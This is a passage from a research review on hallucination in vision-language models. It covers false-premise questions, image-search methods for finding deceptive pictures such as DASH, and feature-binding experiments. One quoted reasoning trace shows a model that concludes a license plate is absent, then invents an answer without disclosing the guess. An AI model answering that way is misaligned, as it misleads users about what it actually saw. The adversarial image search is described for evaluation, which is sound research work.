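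Reasoning had little effect on the direct questions, so it did not generally make the models worse at recognising objects. It did lower scores on questions with a false premise. All five models did worse with reasoning when the question presupposed a look-alike object, and Qwen3.5-Plus fell furthest, from 74.81% to 36.82%.

For the two Qwen3-VL models, the comparison is between separately trained versions, so training may account for part of the difference. The other three models only switch modes, and their average fell even more. GPT-5.4-mini's stricter grades would lower the average without reasoning to 56.4%, but it did not regrade the reasoning results. Even if those scores stayed the same, the drop would still be 16 points.

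More reasoning did not help either. The models wrote more when a question contained a false premise, and the two Seed models showed no steady improvement as Wang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from minimal to high.

#### Errors on objects the model had rejected

When questions presupposed a look-alike object, more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors involved objects that the same model had correctly rejected when asked directly. Wang and colleagues conclude that many failures don't come from resemblance alone.

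The conclusion is sound, but the figure adds little to what the averages already show. With reasoning, the models got 59.8% of the presupposing questions about look-alikes wrong, but only 18.8% of the direct ones. Even if they also got the presupposing question wrong for every look-alike they had misidentified when asked directly, at least 41 of the 59.8 points, or about 69% of the errors, would involve look-alikes they had rejected when asked directly.

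Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort these errors by cause. The most common cause was treating the real object as evidence for the absent one. A less common cause was assuming, without pointing to anything in the picture, that the absent object existed.

#### Two traces

The paper includes two reasoning traces from Qwen3.5-Plus. In the first, the question is whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half of the picture. The model describes the folded paper as "a newspaper or a large magazine", stops mentioning this uncertainty in later steps, and answers that the magazine is in the lower half. This comes close to misidentification, because the model gives the newspaper's position as the magazine's.

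In the second trace, the question is whether the license plate is to the left or right of the street sign. The model writes that there is no license plate, and then "But I have to answer the question". It considers which nearby sign the user might have mistaken for a plate, settles on a "For Rent" sign and answers "right". The model has guessed what the user meant rather than misidentified an object, but it doesn't mention the guess in its answer.

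Some of the other errors may have the same explanation. A person who heard someone call a newspaper a magazine might also just say where the newspaper was. This is helpful if the user has used the wrong word, but harmful if the user believes there is a magazine. We can't tell from the final answer whether the model guessed what the user meant or confused the two objects.

The wording of the questions could help show why a model gives a definite answer. Five of the eight templates compare the absent object with the present one, as in "Is the magazine to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" A model that mistook the newspaper for the magazine would have nothing to compare it with, so a definite answer points to a guess, an invented object or a third object mistaken for the magazine. The other three templates refer only to the picture as a whole, so misidentifying the present object is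 enough to produce an answer. Separate scores for the two groups would be informative, but the published scores combine them.

#### Why reasoning might have this effect

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. The researchers compared eight reasoning VLMs with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from and found that the reasoning versions hallucinated more. The models also gave less attention to the picture as their reasoning got longer. Attention here is the weight a model puts on each part of its input while writing. But length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy typically rose with moderate reasoning before it fell.

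Wang and colleagues measured attention to the present object, such as the newspaper, in 50 pairs of questions. Attention per token was 6.9% lower for the presupposing question than for the direct one during the reasoning, but 17.4% higher during the answer. They take this as evidence that the model stays fixed on the look-alike region. This evidence is weak because the increase during the answer was only 0.0010, with standard deviations around 0.01 and almost equal medians. A model also has to attend to the newspaper to recognise that it is not a magazine.

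Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) provide better evidence about the cause in *Seeing Is Not Checking*. They inserted a sentence at the start of the reasoning of ten open reasoning VLMs and let each model continue. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. On photos of everyday scenes, the models got 94.3% right after a neutral sentence. After a false one, such as a wrong colour for a cap, they got 49.8% right and gave the answer implied by the sentence 46.0% of the time. When a written description replaced the photo, they recovered from the false sentence about 86% of the time.

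The models that accepted the false sentence still attended to the object in question, and doubling the attention to the picture raised or lowered the recovery rate by less than five points. Their reasoning almost never included doubts about the sentence. So once "the magazine" appears in a model's reasoning, the model may continue from the text without checking it against the picture, as the first trace suggests.

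This can't fully explain the PVFH-Bench results, because the false premise there comes from the user, and the source affects how often models recover. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence into the user's prompt, Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery rate rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%.

*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning without hallucinations almost always leads to answers without them. The license plate trace is an exception, since the model correctly states that there is no plate but still places one to the right of the sign. The difference may lie in the task, because that study measured picture descriptions, where nothing prompts the model to mention an absent object.

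Reasoning doesn't always make models worse at handling false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested six language models on text questions about roughly 13,000 claims in health, science and general knowledge. All six handled false claims better with reasoning, although they still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of them. Reasoning may have helped here because a model can write down a fact it remembers and compare it with the claim. Checking a claim against a picture is harder, as Lyu and colleagues found.

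### Training models to reject false premises

Models may accept false premises partly because their training rarely includes any. *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs* attributes this to a shortage of negative examples and too little attention to the picture. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) reports the same shortage in one training set, where every question is about an object in the picture. It proposes training a model to describe pictures without an object being named in advance. In the published examples, models trained on questions describe a bicycle when the picture shows a scooter, while the model trained on descriptions points out the scooter. These are look-alike errors, but a few selected examples don't show how often either kind of model makes them.

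Khayatan and colleagues trained models directly on pairs of answers, one that fits the picture and one that doesn't. Let r₁ be the logarithm of how many times more probable the good answer has become since training began, and r₂ the same for the bad answer. The loss for each pair is

L = −w × log σ(β(r₁ − r₂)),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The weight w is 1, 2 or 3, with higher values for pairs whose answers differ more clearly. The loss falls as the good answer gains on the bad one.

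This training raised LLaVA-1.5's rejection of presupposed objects in HalluScope from 5.9% to 84.7%, and Qwen2-VL's from 58.0% to 82.8%. But LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at recognising objects that were present fell from 94.9% to 84.3%.

CP-Bench, a benchmark that pairs false premises with true ones, shows the drawback more clearly. Qwen2-VL's rejection of false premises rose from 19.2% to 75.0%, while its acceptance of true ones fell from 88.0% to 69.6%. The gain was much larger than the loss, so the model got better at telling them apart, but it also became more likely to reject premises of either kind.

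PVFH-Bench can't detect that kind of suspicion. All its questions about position and size concern absent objects, so a model that rejected every such question would score 100% on both presupposing sets. It could still answer the direct questions normally, because they are worded differently. Asking whether the newspaper is in the upper or lower half would identify such a model.

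## What in a picture triggers the wrong label: DASH, ORIC and SpuriVerse

A model's wrong answer to a confusing question doesn't show which feature of the picture caused the error. PVFH-Bench has the same limitation because its look-alikes can both suit the scene and resemble something in it, and either could be the cause. Several teams have tried to find the responsible feature, either by searching huge collections for pictures that a model gets wrong or by changing one thing in a picture and asking again.

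### Cues on an object and cues around it

A cue on an object is a feature of the mislabelled object itself, such as its shape, colour or texture. A cue around it is anything else in the picture, such as the background, a flag in the corner or other objects that often appear with it. Suppose a model mistakes someone else's doll for the sks. The cue is on the object if the model makes this mistake because both dolls are pink. The cue is around the object if the reference photos all show the sks on a white shelf and the model picks whatever stands on a white shelf.

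Researchers have long studied cues on the object with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of pictures that a model names by their shape and N_texture the number it names by their texture. Standard image classifiers such as ResNet-50 favour texture in 70% to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

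But this test doesn't separate shape cues from texture cues. In the standard images, the texture fills the background as well as the object. When the *Visual Anagrams* experiments removed it from the background, the shape bias of ordinary classifiers rose about as much as it does after special training on restyled images, so part of the apparent preference for texture came from the background. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* adds that the texture in some of these images still contains outlines of its source object, so a "texture" answer may depend on shape.

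The preference also depends on training. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image encoders mostly followed texture, while encoders trained with language guidance relied much more on shape. Many VLMs use encoders that learned from captions, so results from older classifiers may overstate how much VLMs rely on texture.

### DASH: searching the web for deceptive pictures

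Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for misleading cues without deciding in advance what they might be. They took 380 kinds of object and searched for pictures in which a VLM answers "yes" to "Can you see a … in this image?" although the object is absent. The search runs automatically:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might make a model expect the object but that contain neither the object nor its parts. For a hummingbird, one description is of a bird feeder in a garden.
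2. An image generator turns each description into a picture. The program then adjusts the generator's inputs in 25 steps, so that the VLM becomes more likely to answer "yes" while a separate object detector still finds nothing.
3. For each generated picture, the program retrieves the 20 most similar real pictures from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It keeps those for which the VLM answers "yes" and the detector's confidence is below 0.1.
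4. For each picture that remains, it retrieves 50 more that resemble it, removes near-duplicates and applies the same filter. A one-off error would mostly disappear here.
5. It groups the successful pictures into clusters by similarity.

A simpler version, DASH-LLM, skips the second step and searches with the written descriptions. The full version, DASH-OPT, adjusts the generator's inputs C to minimise

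L(C) = −log p_VLM("yes" | image, question) − log(1 − p_det(object | image)).

The first term falls as the VLM becomes more confident that the object is there. The second term rises if the detector finds the object, which stops the generator from drawing the object.

Augustin and colleagues ran DASH-LLM and DASH-OPT on PaliGemma, a small open VLM, and on two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They found about 950,000 pictures in more than 19,000 clusters, although a picture can count more than once if several searches found it. DASH-OPT found more pictures than DASH-LLM for every model, with 221,700 against 99,300 for PaliGemma.

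#### What the clusters have in common

Some clusters share a feature with the missing object, and others show a scene where it might appear:

| Object reported | What the pictures showed | Likely cue |
|---|---|---|
| Puck | Stacked oranges and other round things | Shape |
| Bluehead, a fish | Blue furniture and rooms | Colour |
| Strawberry | Festive wreaths | Red and green colouring |
| Fireboat | Police using water cannons | Equipment found on fireboats |
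| Cello | Sheet music | Things that appear with cellos |
| Ptarmigan, a mountain bird | Mountainsides | Habitat, or peaks named after the bird |
| Beehive | Portraits of women | The hairstyle of the same name |

In the last two rows, the model may link the picture to the label through the word itself, rather than through anything on or around the object. A model trained on captions about Ptarmigan Peak could connect "ptarmigan" with mountains even if no training picture showed the bird there. Augustin and colleagues checked several of the mountain pictures and found that they showed places with unrelated names, so the model had extended the link to mountains in general.

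DASH-OPT was better at finding unexpected cues. One search for leopards began with a description of cracks in a rock. The adjustments changed the generated picture to beads, and the web search then returned real photos of beads in which PaliGemma also wrongly detected a leopard. For "dam", DASH-LLM found four clusters with LLaVA-NeXT, all closely related to water. DASH-OPT found ten, including cartoon frogs, orange leaves and a park bench.

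These explanations are guesses from looking at the clusters. Pictures of stacked oranges share a shape, but also a colour, a texture and often a market stall. Augustin and colleagues did not change the shape while keeping the rest the same, so they show that the model reliably gets a certain kind of picture wrong, but not which feature causes the error.

How strongly a cue in a picture affects the model's answer can also depend on the question's wording. On the pictures that DASH-OPT had found for PaliGemma, the model answered "yes" 87.8% of the time when asked whether the object could be seen in the image, but only 27.8% of the time when asked "Is … in the image?" PaliGemma's training had included questions worded almost exactly like the second one.

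Rare objects were the easiest to exploit. For PaliGemma, the least common group yielded an average of 506 deceptive pictures per object, and more common groups yielded fewer. A model that has learned little about an object's appearance is poorly equipped to rule the object out when the scene suggests it. The same may apply to a personal object such as the sks, for which a model has only a few reference images.

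#### What the detector lets through

If the detector misses an object that is there, DASH counts a correct "yes" as an error. Augustin and colleagues checked ten pictures for each of the 380 objects and found the object in 5.2% of them, with another 7.8% unclear. The detector's mistakes were concentrated in a few categories. For example, it did not count trucks as cars, and it missed plush mice and coloured eggs. The error rate is low enough that most clusters must be genuine, but a cluster for one of these categories could be spurious.

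The detector also limits which cues DASH can find. DASH discards a picture if the detector's confidence that the object is present exceeds 0.1. This might exclude a lime from a search for lemons, and it would exclude any scene where the detector and the VLM both wrongly detect the object. DASH therefore probably undercounts close look-alikes, which are the most likely to cause misidentification.

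#### Do the same pictures fool other models?

To find out how far the errors depend on one model, Augustin and colleagues gave the pictures to other VLMs. The table shows results for the pictures that DASH-OPT found for PaliGemma, next to how often each model recognised objects that were present in ordinary photos:

| Model | "Yes" when absent | "Yes" when present |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic, CLIP encoder | 49% | 83% |
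| Prismatic, SigLIP encoder | 34% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna language model | 43% | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral language model | 23% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Llama 3 language model | 22% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 15% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-Vision-11B | 10% | 80% |

The two Prismatic models have the same language model but different image encoders, and the LLaVA-NeXT models differ only in their language model. Changing either component made a large difference. A general tendency to answer "yes" explains some of this difference, since the models that accepted more false objects also recognised more real ones. But replacing Vicuna with Mistral cut false reports by 20 points and correct ones by only four, so the Mistral version must also be better at telling real objects from false ones.

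*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) tested the encoder's role directly by degrading the image features in LLaVA-1.5-7B in several ways. Each change lowered the model's accuracy on POPE, while a stronger encoder raised it. A misleading cue can therefore begin in the encoder, before the language model processes the question.

#### A harder benchmark and a fine-tuning test

Augustin and colleagues also built a benchmark, DASH-B, from pictures that fooled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2. It covers 70 objects and has 1,341 pictures in which two people confirmed that the object was missing, plus about as many that do contain the object. GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected the missing object in 77% of cases and InternVL2.5-26B in 57%, whereas most models reject well over 90% on POPE. These models are old now, and the low scores don't show how often such errors occur in normal use, because the pictures without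 the object were chosen from those that had already fooled two strong models.

The team also trained PaliGemma to answer "no" to deceptive pictures and "yes" to pictures with the object. For each object, they kept one cluster of deceptive pictures out of the training data. The model had answered "yes" to every picture in these clusters before training, and afterwards it answered "no" to 57.6% of them. Learning that oranges are not pucks therefore helped somewhat with other things that the model had taken for pucks. An earlier attempt reached 77.7%, but recognition of present objects fell from 81.1% to 76.0%. Using more varied photos of the present objects corrected this drop but reduced the gain on deceptive pictures.

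On DASH-B, reported accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. The size of this gain is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for how often the untrained model recognised objects that were present, 86.4% and 97.7%. If the higher figure is correct, accuracy rose by only about six points, and recognition of present objects fell to 90.0%.

### ORIC: objects out of place

DASH looks only for cases where a model reports an object that isn't there. An unexpected setting can also make a model miss an object, and *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests for both errors. In its examples, GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

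ORIC's benchmark has 1,000 photos from MSCOCO, with 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones. To choose present objects, ORIC divides the labelled objects in a photo into a larger and a smaller half by area. GPT-5 receives only the names of the larger objects and predicts whether each smaller one is also present. A smaller object qualifies if GPT-5 wrongly predicts that it is absent. To choose absent objects, ORIC pairs the photo with the one most similar to it and uses CLIP to find the absent objects whose names best fit that second photo.

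The main score is macro F1. For "yes" answers, precision is the share that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that get one. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The macro score averages this with the same figure for "no" answers. Random guessing scores about 50. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6, GPT-5 78.6 and InternVL3-9B 76.9. Judging by its detailed scores, GPT-5 missed about 29% of the present objects and reported about 13% of the absent ones. The other two models also missed more objects than they falsely reported.

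#### Is the setting really the cause?

According to Li and colleagues, the errors occur when the part of the picture that shows the object is unclear and the model relies on the rest of the scene, which suggests the wrong object. Relying on the scene is sensible in everyday photos, since a blurred round thing on a baseball field is usually a ball. It becomes a shortcut when the model lets the scene outweigh clear evidence.

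To test the role of the setting, Li and colleagues took 50 questions from POPE and kept the photos and correct answers but changed the object in each question. A question about a baseball bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle. Four models' F1 scores fell from 96 or more to between 58 and 61. They rule out visual difficulty as the reason because the photos are identical, but the objects differ, and a vehicle at the edge of a field may be smaller or less clear than the bat. In another pair, the new question is about a sheep in a photo that contains a cow. A cow both resembles a sheep and suggests a farm, so either cue could cause a wrong "yes".

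An earlier version of ORIC included two better checks. In one, which compared objects of similar size, models missed more objects in ORIC than in POPE in every size group. For large objects, GPT-4o's recall fell from 94.9% to 87.4% and InternVL3-9B's from 96.3% to 86.5%, so small size can't explain the whole effect.

The other check replaced the chosen objects with random ones. GPT-4o rejected 85.7% of random absent objects but only 71.7% of those that fitted the scene. It recognised 85.9% of random present objects and 79.6% of the unexpected ones. Context, or something closely tied to it, evidently affects both how often the model reports absent objects and how often it misses present ones. Object detectors have the same weakness. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a detector that accepts object names as text, rejected 85.5% of the random absent objects but only 53.1% of the plausible ones. This supports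 the suspicion that DASH discards some deceptive scenes because they fool its detector too.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B with reinforcement learning on 600 questions of this kind. The model improved on ORIC and on two other hallucination benchmarks, AMBER and HallusionBench, so the gain did not depend entirely on the format of the training questions.

### SpuriVerse: starting from a model's own errors

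In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o then proposed a misleading cue for 1,717 of these errors, and human reviewers accepted 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella under a clear sky, and the model answers that the weather is rainy.

Unlike DASH, SpuriVerse then compared pictures with and without the suspected cue. For each of the 194 errors, it generated ten of each kind, all with the same right answer. In the umbrella example, every picture shows sunny weather, but only half include an umbrella. SpuriVerse kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

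Ten pictures per group is a small sample. If a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly on each picture, regardless of its content, a gap of at least 30 points in the required direction would appear about 13% of the time, and at least one of three such models would show it about a third of the time. Since 64% of the cues passed, chance can't explain most of them, but some of the 124 may have passed by chance.

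#### Mostly cues around the object

Yang and colleagues sorted the cues into six categories. In 33.1% of cases, the cue was an object that often appears with the wrong answer, such as ski poles that made a model report skiing when the person was walking. In others, the cue was the background, as when a model described someone beside a lake as wet. Two smaller categories cover cues on the object itself, either its texture or material (a scarf taken for a stuffed toy) or its resemblance to something else (a mannequin taken for a person).

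The largest category, at 37.1%, is visual predominance, in which the model responds to the most prominent thing in the picture. When asked about someone sitting in a corner, it may describe the person jumping in the middle. Confusion VQA tries to catch a similar error, but here the two people need not look alike. Size and position alone could explain the mistake.

#### Scores on the 124 cues

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original pictures, on the ten generated pictures with each cue and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Six of the results were:

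| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o was bound to score low on the original pictures, because the team chose ones it had failed on. It is more informative that all the other models scored below chance on these pictures. They must have tended to pick the same wrong answers, although any mislabelled questions would have the same effect. The large gap between scores on these pictures and on the ordinary questions is harder to interpret, because the ordinary questions may be easier. The pairs of generated pictures are better evidence that the cues matter.

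Prompting the models to describe any misleading features and then answer without using them raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 37.9% to 51.6%. Their accuracy on ordinary questions changed by only about two points. In many cases, then, the models could get the right answer from the picture but did not do so by default.

#### What training on the cues did

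The team next trained two models on some of the cues and tested them on others. The table shows accuracy on the original pictures for cues that the models had not seen in training, and on ordinary questions:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-11B, new cues | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, new cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
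| Original pictures with cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on new cues. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to ignore dominant cues in general and consider the whole scene. They attribute the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions to the models' reliance on shortcuts, which usually give the right answer.

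In every training question about a cue, the option that the cue suggests is wrong. A model could instead learn to reject whichever option fits the scene best, without examining the picture more carefully. That rule would work on new cues but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually correct, and the table shows this pattern. A model could similarly learn always to choose "none of the above" in Confusion VQA. A fair test would include pictures in which the cue suggests the right answer, such as a person with an umbrella in the rain.

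### Changing one thing: skis and flags

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, measured the effect of co-occurrence by editing real photos. They replaced one object with another that seldom appears in such a scene, for example a skier with a bear, then asked about an object they had left in place, such as the skis. Across nine models, accuracy on the unchanged objects fell by 1.8 to 8.1 points. The effect is modest, perhaps because the snow still suggests skis. Some of the drop may be an artefact, since the editing can blur or damage the skis. The team discarded poor images by hand, but they did not also try replacing the skier with another person, which would have separated the effect of co-occurrence from that of the editing.

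A cue can mislead a model much more when it suggests a specific answer. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2026), Irawan, Hanif and colleagues showed models a dish, garment or musical instrument and asked for its name and country of origin. They then pasted a small flag or landmark from another country into a corner of the photo, leaving the item itself unchanged. The flag lowered average accuracy by up to 18.4%, and the landmark by up to 6.9%.

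Irawan and colleagues also counted how often a wrong answer named the planted country, which separates errors that follow the cue from ordinary ignorance.

### Which cues a confusing question can detect

A confusing question can detect either kind of cue, but only if the cue leads the model to a particular decoy. If a model picks a second pink doll because of its colour, the cue is on the object. If it picks the SONY box because the box is large and central, or because it stands on the same shelf as the doll in the reference photos, the cue is around the object. In both cases the model gives the decoy's trait, so the answer doesn't show which cue was responsible.

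To find which cue is responsible, one needs a second picture that differs only in that cue. For example, one could colour the box pink, or move it from the shelf to the floor, and ask about the brand again. If the model answers "SONY" more often when the box is pink, colour is part of the cause.

A confusing question would fail to detect many of the errors in this research. A model that reports a ptarmigan on an empty mountainside has not mistaken another object for the bird, so there is no decoy trait to include among the options. A model that overlooks the doll because it sits in an unlikely place, as in ORIC, might find no sks in the picture and choose "none of the above", which Confusion VQA would mark as correct.

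## Whether models mix up the features of two objects: binding experiments

In a binding error, a model finds the right object but gives it a trait of another, such as when it assigns the brand on a box to a doll. This is different from picking the wrong object because of a misleading cue. Psychologists studied binding errors in people long before VLMs existed, and their explanations have shaped much of the research on models.

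### The binding problem in human vision

Suppose a picture shows a red square and a blue circle. A viewer could register both colours and both shapes without knowing which colour goes with which shape, and then couldn't tell this picture from one of a blue square and a red circle. The binding problem is how a visual system keeps track of which features belong to the same object. When binding fails, the viewer may report a red circle that isn't there, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction.

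*Attention and binding in visual working memory* summarises an influential solution proposed by the psychologist Anne Treisman. In her theory, the visual system first analyses colour and shape separately, across the whole scene at once. Attention then joins the features at one location at a time. This explains why people quickly find an object with a unique colour but need longer to find a blue square among red squares and blue triangles. All the other objects share either the blue square's colour or its shape, so people have to check the objects one by one.

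Treisman and Schmidt tested how people perceive objects they can't fully attend to. They briefly showed participants three coloured letters flanked by black digits, and had them name the digits before reporting the letters. Participants often combined the colour of one letter with the shape of another. *Demystifying visual awareness* explains these errors differently, arguing that the whole task was too complex. The experimenters had adjusted the display time until the task was neither too easy nor too hard, and at that level people make the most obvious errors, such as swapping features they have seen. Similarly, a model that is unsure of an object's colour might name one that is visible elsewhere in the picture, and its answer would look like a binding error.

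VLMs process all parts of an image in parallel, with no built-in step that selects one location at a time. Chodavarapu suggests this makes them prone to the same errors people make when they have no time to attend to each object.

### More errors when objects share features

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on four models that are now old: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In one task, the models had to say whether a picture contained a particular target among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target had a unique colour, such as a green circle among red ones, every model was always right. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number of objects grew. So the number of objects alone can't explain the errors.

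The models also counted objects more accurately when each had its own colour and shape than when all were identical. This is weaker evidence that they mix up features, because swapping features between identical objects changes nothing. The models may instead have lost track of which objects they had already counted.

A third task measured the effect of shared features more directly. The models had to list every object in a crowded picture, and Campbell and colleagues counted the feature triplets in the picture. A feature triplet is three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. A picture of four objects contains four triplets if the objects combine two colours with two shapes, and none if they share no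 features.

The models made more errors in pictures with more triplets and in those with more objects. The error score was the number of changes needed to correct the model's list, so it included omitted and misread objects as well as illusory conjunctions. The result fits the binding explanation, but it doesn't show how many of the errors were illusory conjunctions.

In the last task, the models compared pairs of objects, with all the pairs in one picture or each pair in its own. Separating the pairs raised GPT-4v's accuracy at listing all the features from 85% to 100%, as expected if the other objects had interfered. Gemini listed all the features correctly either way, but solved only 56% of the comparison problems with one picture and 60% with separate ones, so its failures on the full task must have had a cause other than interference.

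### Position as an index

How does a model keep features together when it succeeds? Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked inside Qwen2-VL-7B while it completed captions. For example, a picture might show a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, with a caption that mentions only the first two. The model has to supply "green triangle". Their experiments point to three steps:

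1. The model matches each description in the caption to the image and retrieves that object's position.
2. From these positions, it works out the position of the object that the caption hasn't mentioned.
3. It uses that position to look up the object's colour and shape.

The model thus uses an object's position as an index to look up its features. The model's internal vectors fit this account. Just before the model named the missing object, the vectors in layer 19 grouped by the object's position. By layer 27, they grouped by its colour and shape.

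To test whether the model really used this index, the team changed it without changing the picture. Each visual token has a key in every layer, a vector that affects how much attention other tokens pay to it. Let K_A and K_B be the keys of the objects at positions A and B, and let D be the average difference between keys at those positions over many pictures. The team replaced the keys with

K_A′ = K_A + D and K_B′ = K_B − D.

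They then asked for the colour of the shape at A. When they made the change in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the colour of the object at B in 93% to 99% of cases. The same change in earlier layers had much less effect. The change created an artificial binding error, in which the model answered a question about one object with another object's colour.

For the expanded version, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied seven models and added computer-generated pictures of two coloured animals against realistic backgrounds. Changing the index at any of the three steps made the models describe the other animal in more than 79% of cases. This may be optimistic because it uses the best-performing settings of the intervention. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the position signal mainly to the image encoder, with a smaller contribution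 from the language model. It also reports that strengthening the signal corrected binding failures in natural images.

#### Errors from a weak index

In the first version of the study, Assouel and colleagues compared grids whose objects shared few features with grids whose objects shared many. The position signal was weaker when many features were shared. The team then replaced the model's internal vector in layer 18 with an average from the easier grids, choosing trials whose missing object was in the same position. The table shows how often the model described the missing object correctly:

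| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. It supplied the correct object's position, so many of the errors must have arisen before the model looked up any features. The remaining errors may have arisen during the lookup, or the average may have been an imperfect substitute.

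Researchers call all of these binding errors, but the distinction between the steps matters for confusing questions. If a model retrieves the wrong position, it will describe the wrong object, perhaps perfectly, which in the case of the doll would be misidentification. If it retrieves the right position but takes features from elsewhere, it has found the target and given it the wrong trait, and only this is a binding error in the sense used for the doll.

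### Pointing to one object at a time

The index might weaken because the model represents similar objects with similar vectors. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* by showing Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape and measuring how similar the resulting vectors were. If the model uses a compositional code, it builds each object from shared parts, so a red L should be closer to a red T than to a blue T. If it uses a conjunctive code, each combination has its own representation, so a red L is no closer to a red T than to any other object.

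The model's similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the ideal compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. A purely compositional model would also get about 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so the second figure doesn't mean that the model partly uses a conjunctive code. The two ideal patterns overlap because both make each object identical to itself, and their correlation with each other is 0.63 if objects that share one feature count as half similar. LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma-3-12B also came closer to the compositional pattern.

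A compositional code helps a model recognise new combinations, but it also makes objects with shared features easier to confuse. In pictures with one target and 49 other objects, Qwen2.5-VL attended mostly to the objects that shared the target's colour or shape. This shows that similar objects compete to be selected as the target, but it doesn't show that the model gave one object's features to another, because a careful search would also have to check the similar objects.

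Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained two versions of the model to look for a target. The direct version just gave an answer, while the pointing version first wrote the coordinates, shape and colour of one object after another. No training picture had more than one target. Both versions were almost always right on new pictures with a single target, but only the pointing version did well with several. More targets should make the task easier, so the direct version had apparently learned a shortcut that worked only on pictures like those in training. The pointing version also paid more attention to the target and much less to the distractors than the direct version did.

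The pointing version was also better at counting. After training on pictures with at most ten objects, it could count up to 15, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts. This comparison is weaker evidence about binding, because the direct version had not been trained on any answer above ten, whereas the pointing version could number the objects as it pointed to them. In photos of real scenes, pointing helped with larger counts, but both versions did poorly even on the numbers they had been trained on.

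The model did best when it gave each object's coordinates before describing it. It did worse when it described the object first or when dots replaced the coordinates, so the benefit didn't come just from writing more. This fits the idea that the model uses an object's position to access its features.

### Whether the information is there at all

A binding error could mean that the model's internal vectors don't record which features belong together, or that they do and the model fails to use this information. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, give a way to measure the first possibility. They define conditional binding information as

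I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **F** is the list of features in the picture, such as red, blue, square and circle.
- **O** is the list of objects in the picture, each a particular combination of features.
- **Z** is the model's internal representation of the picture.
- **H** is uncertainty, measured in bits. H(O | F) is the uncertainty about the objects that remains once the features are known, and H(O | Z, F) is what remains once the representation is known too.

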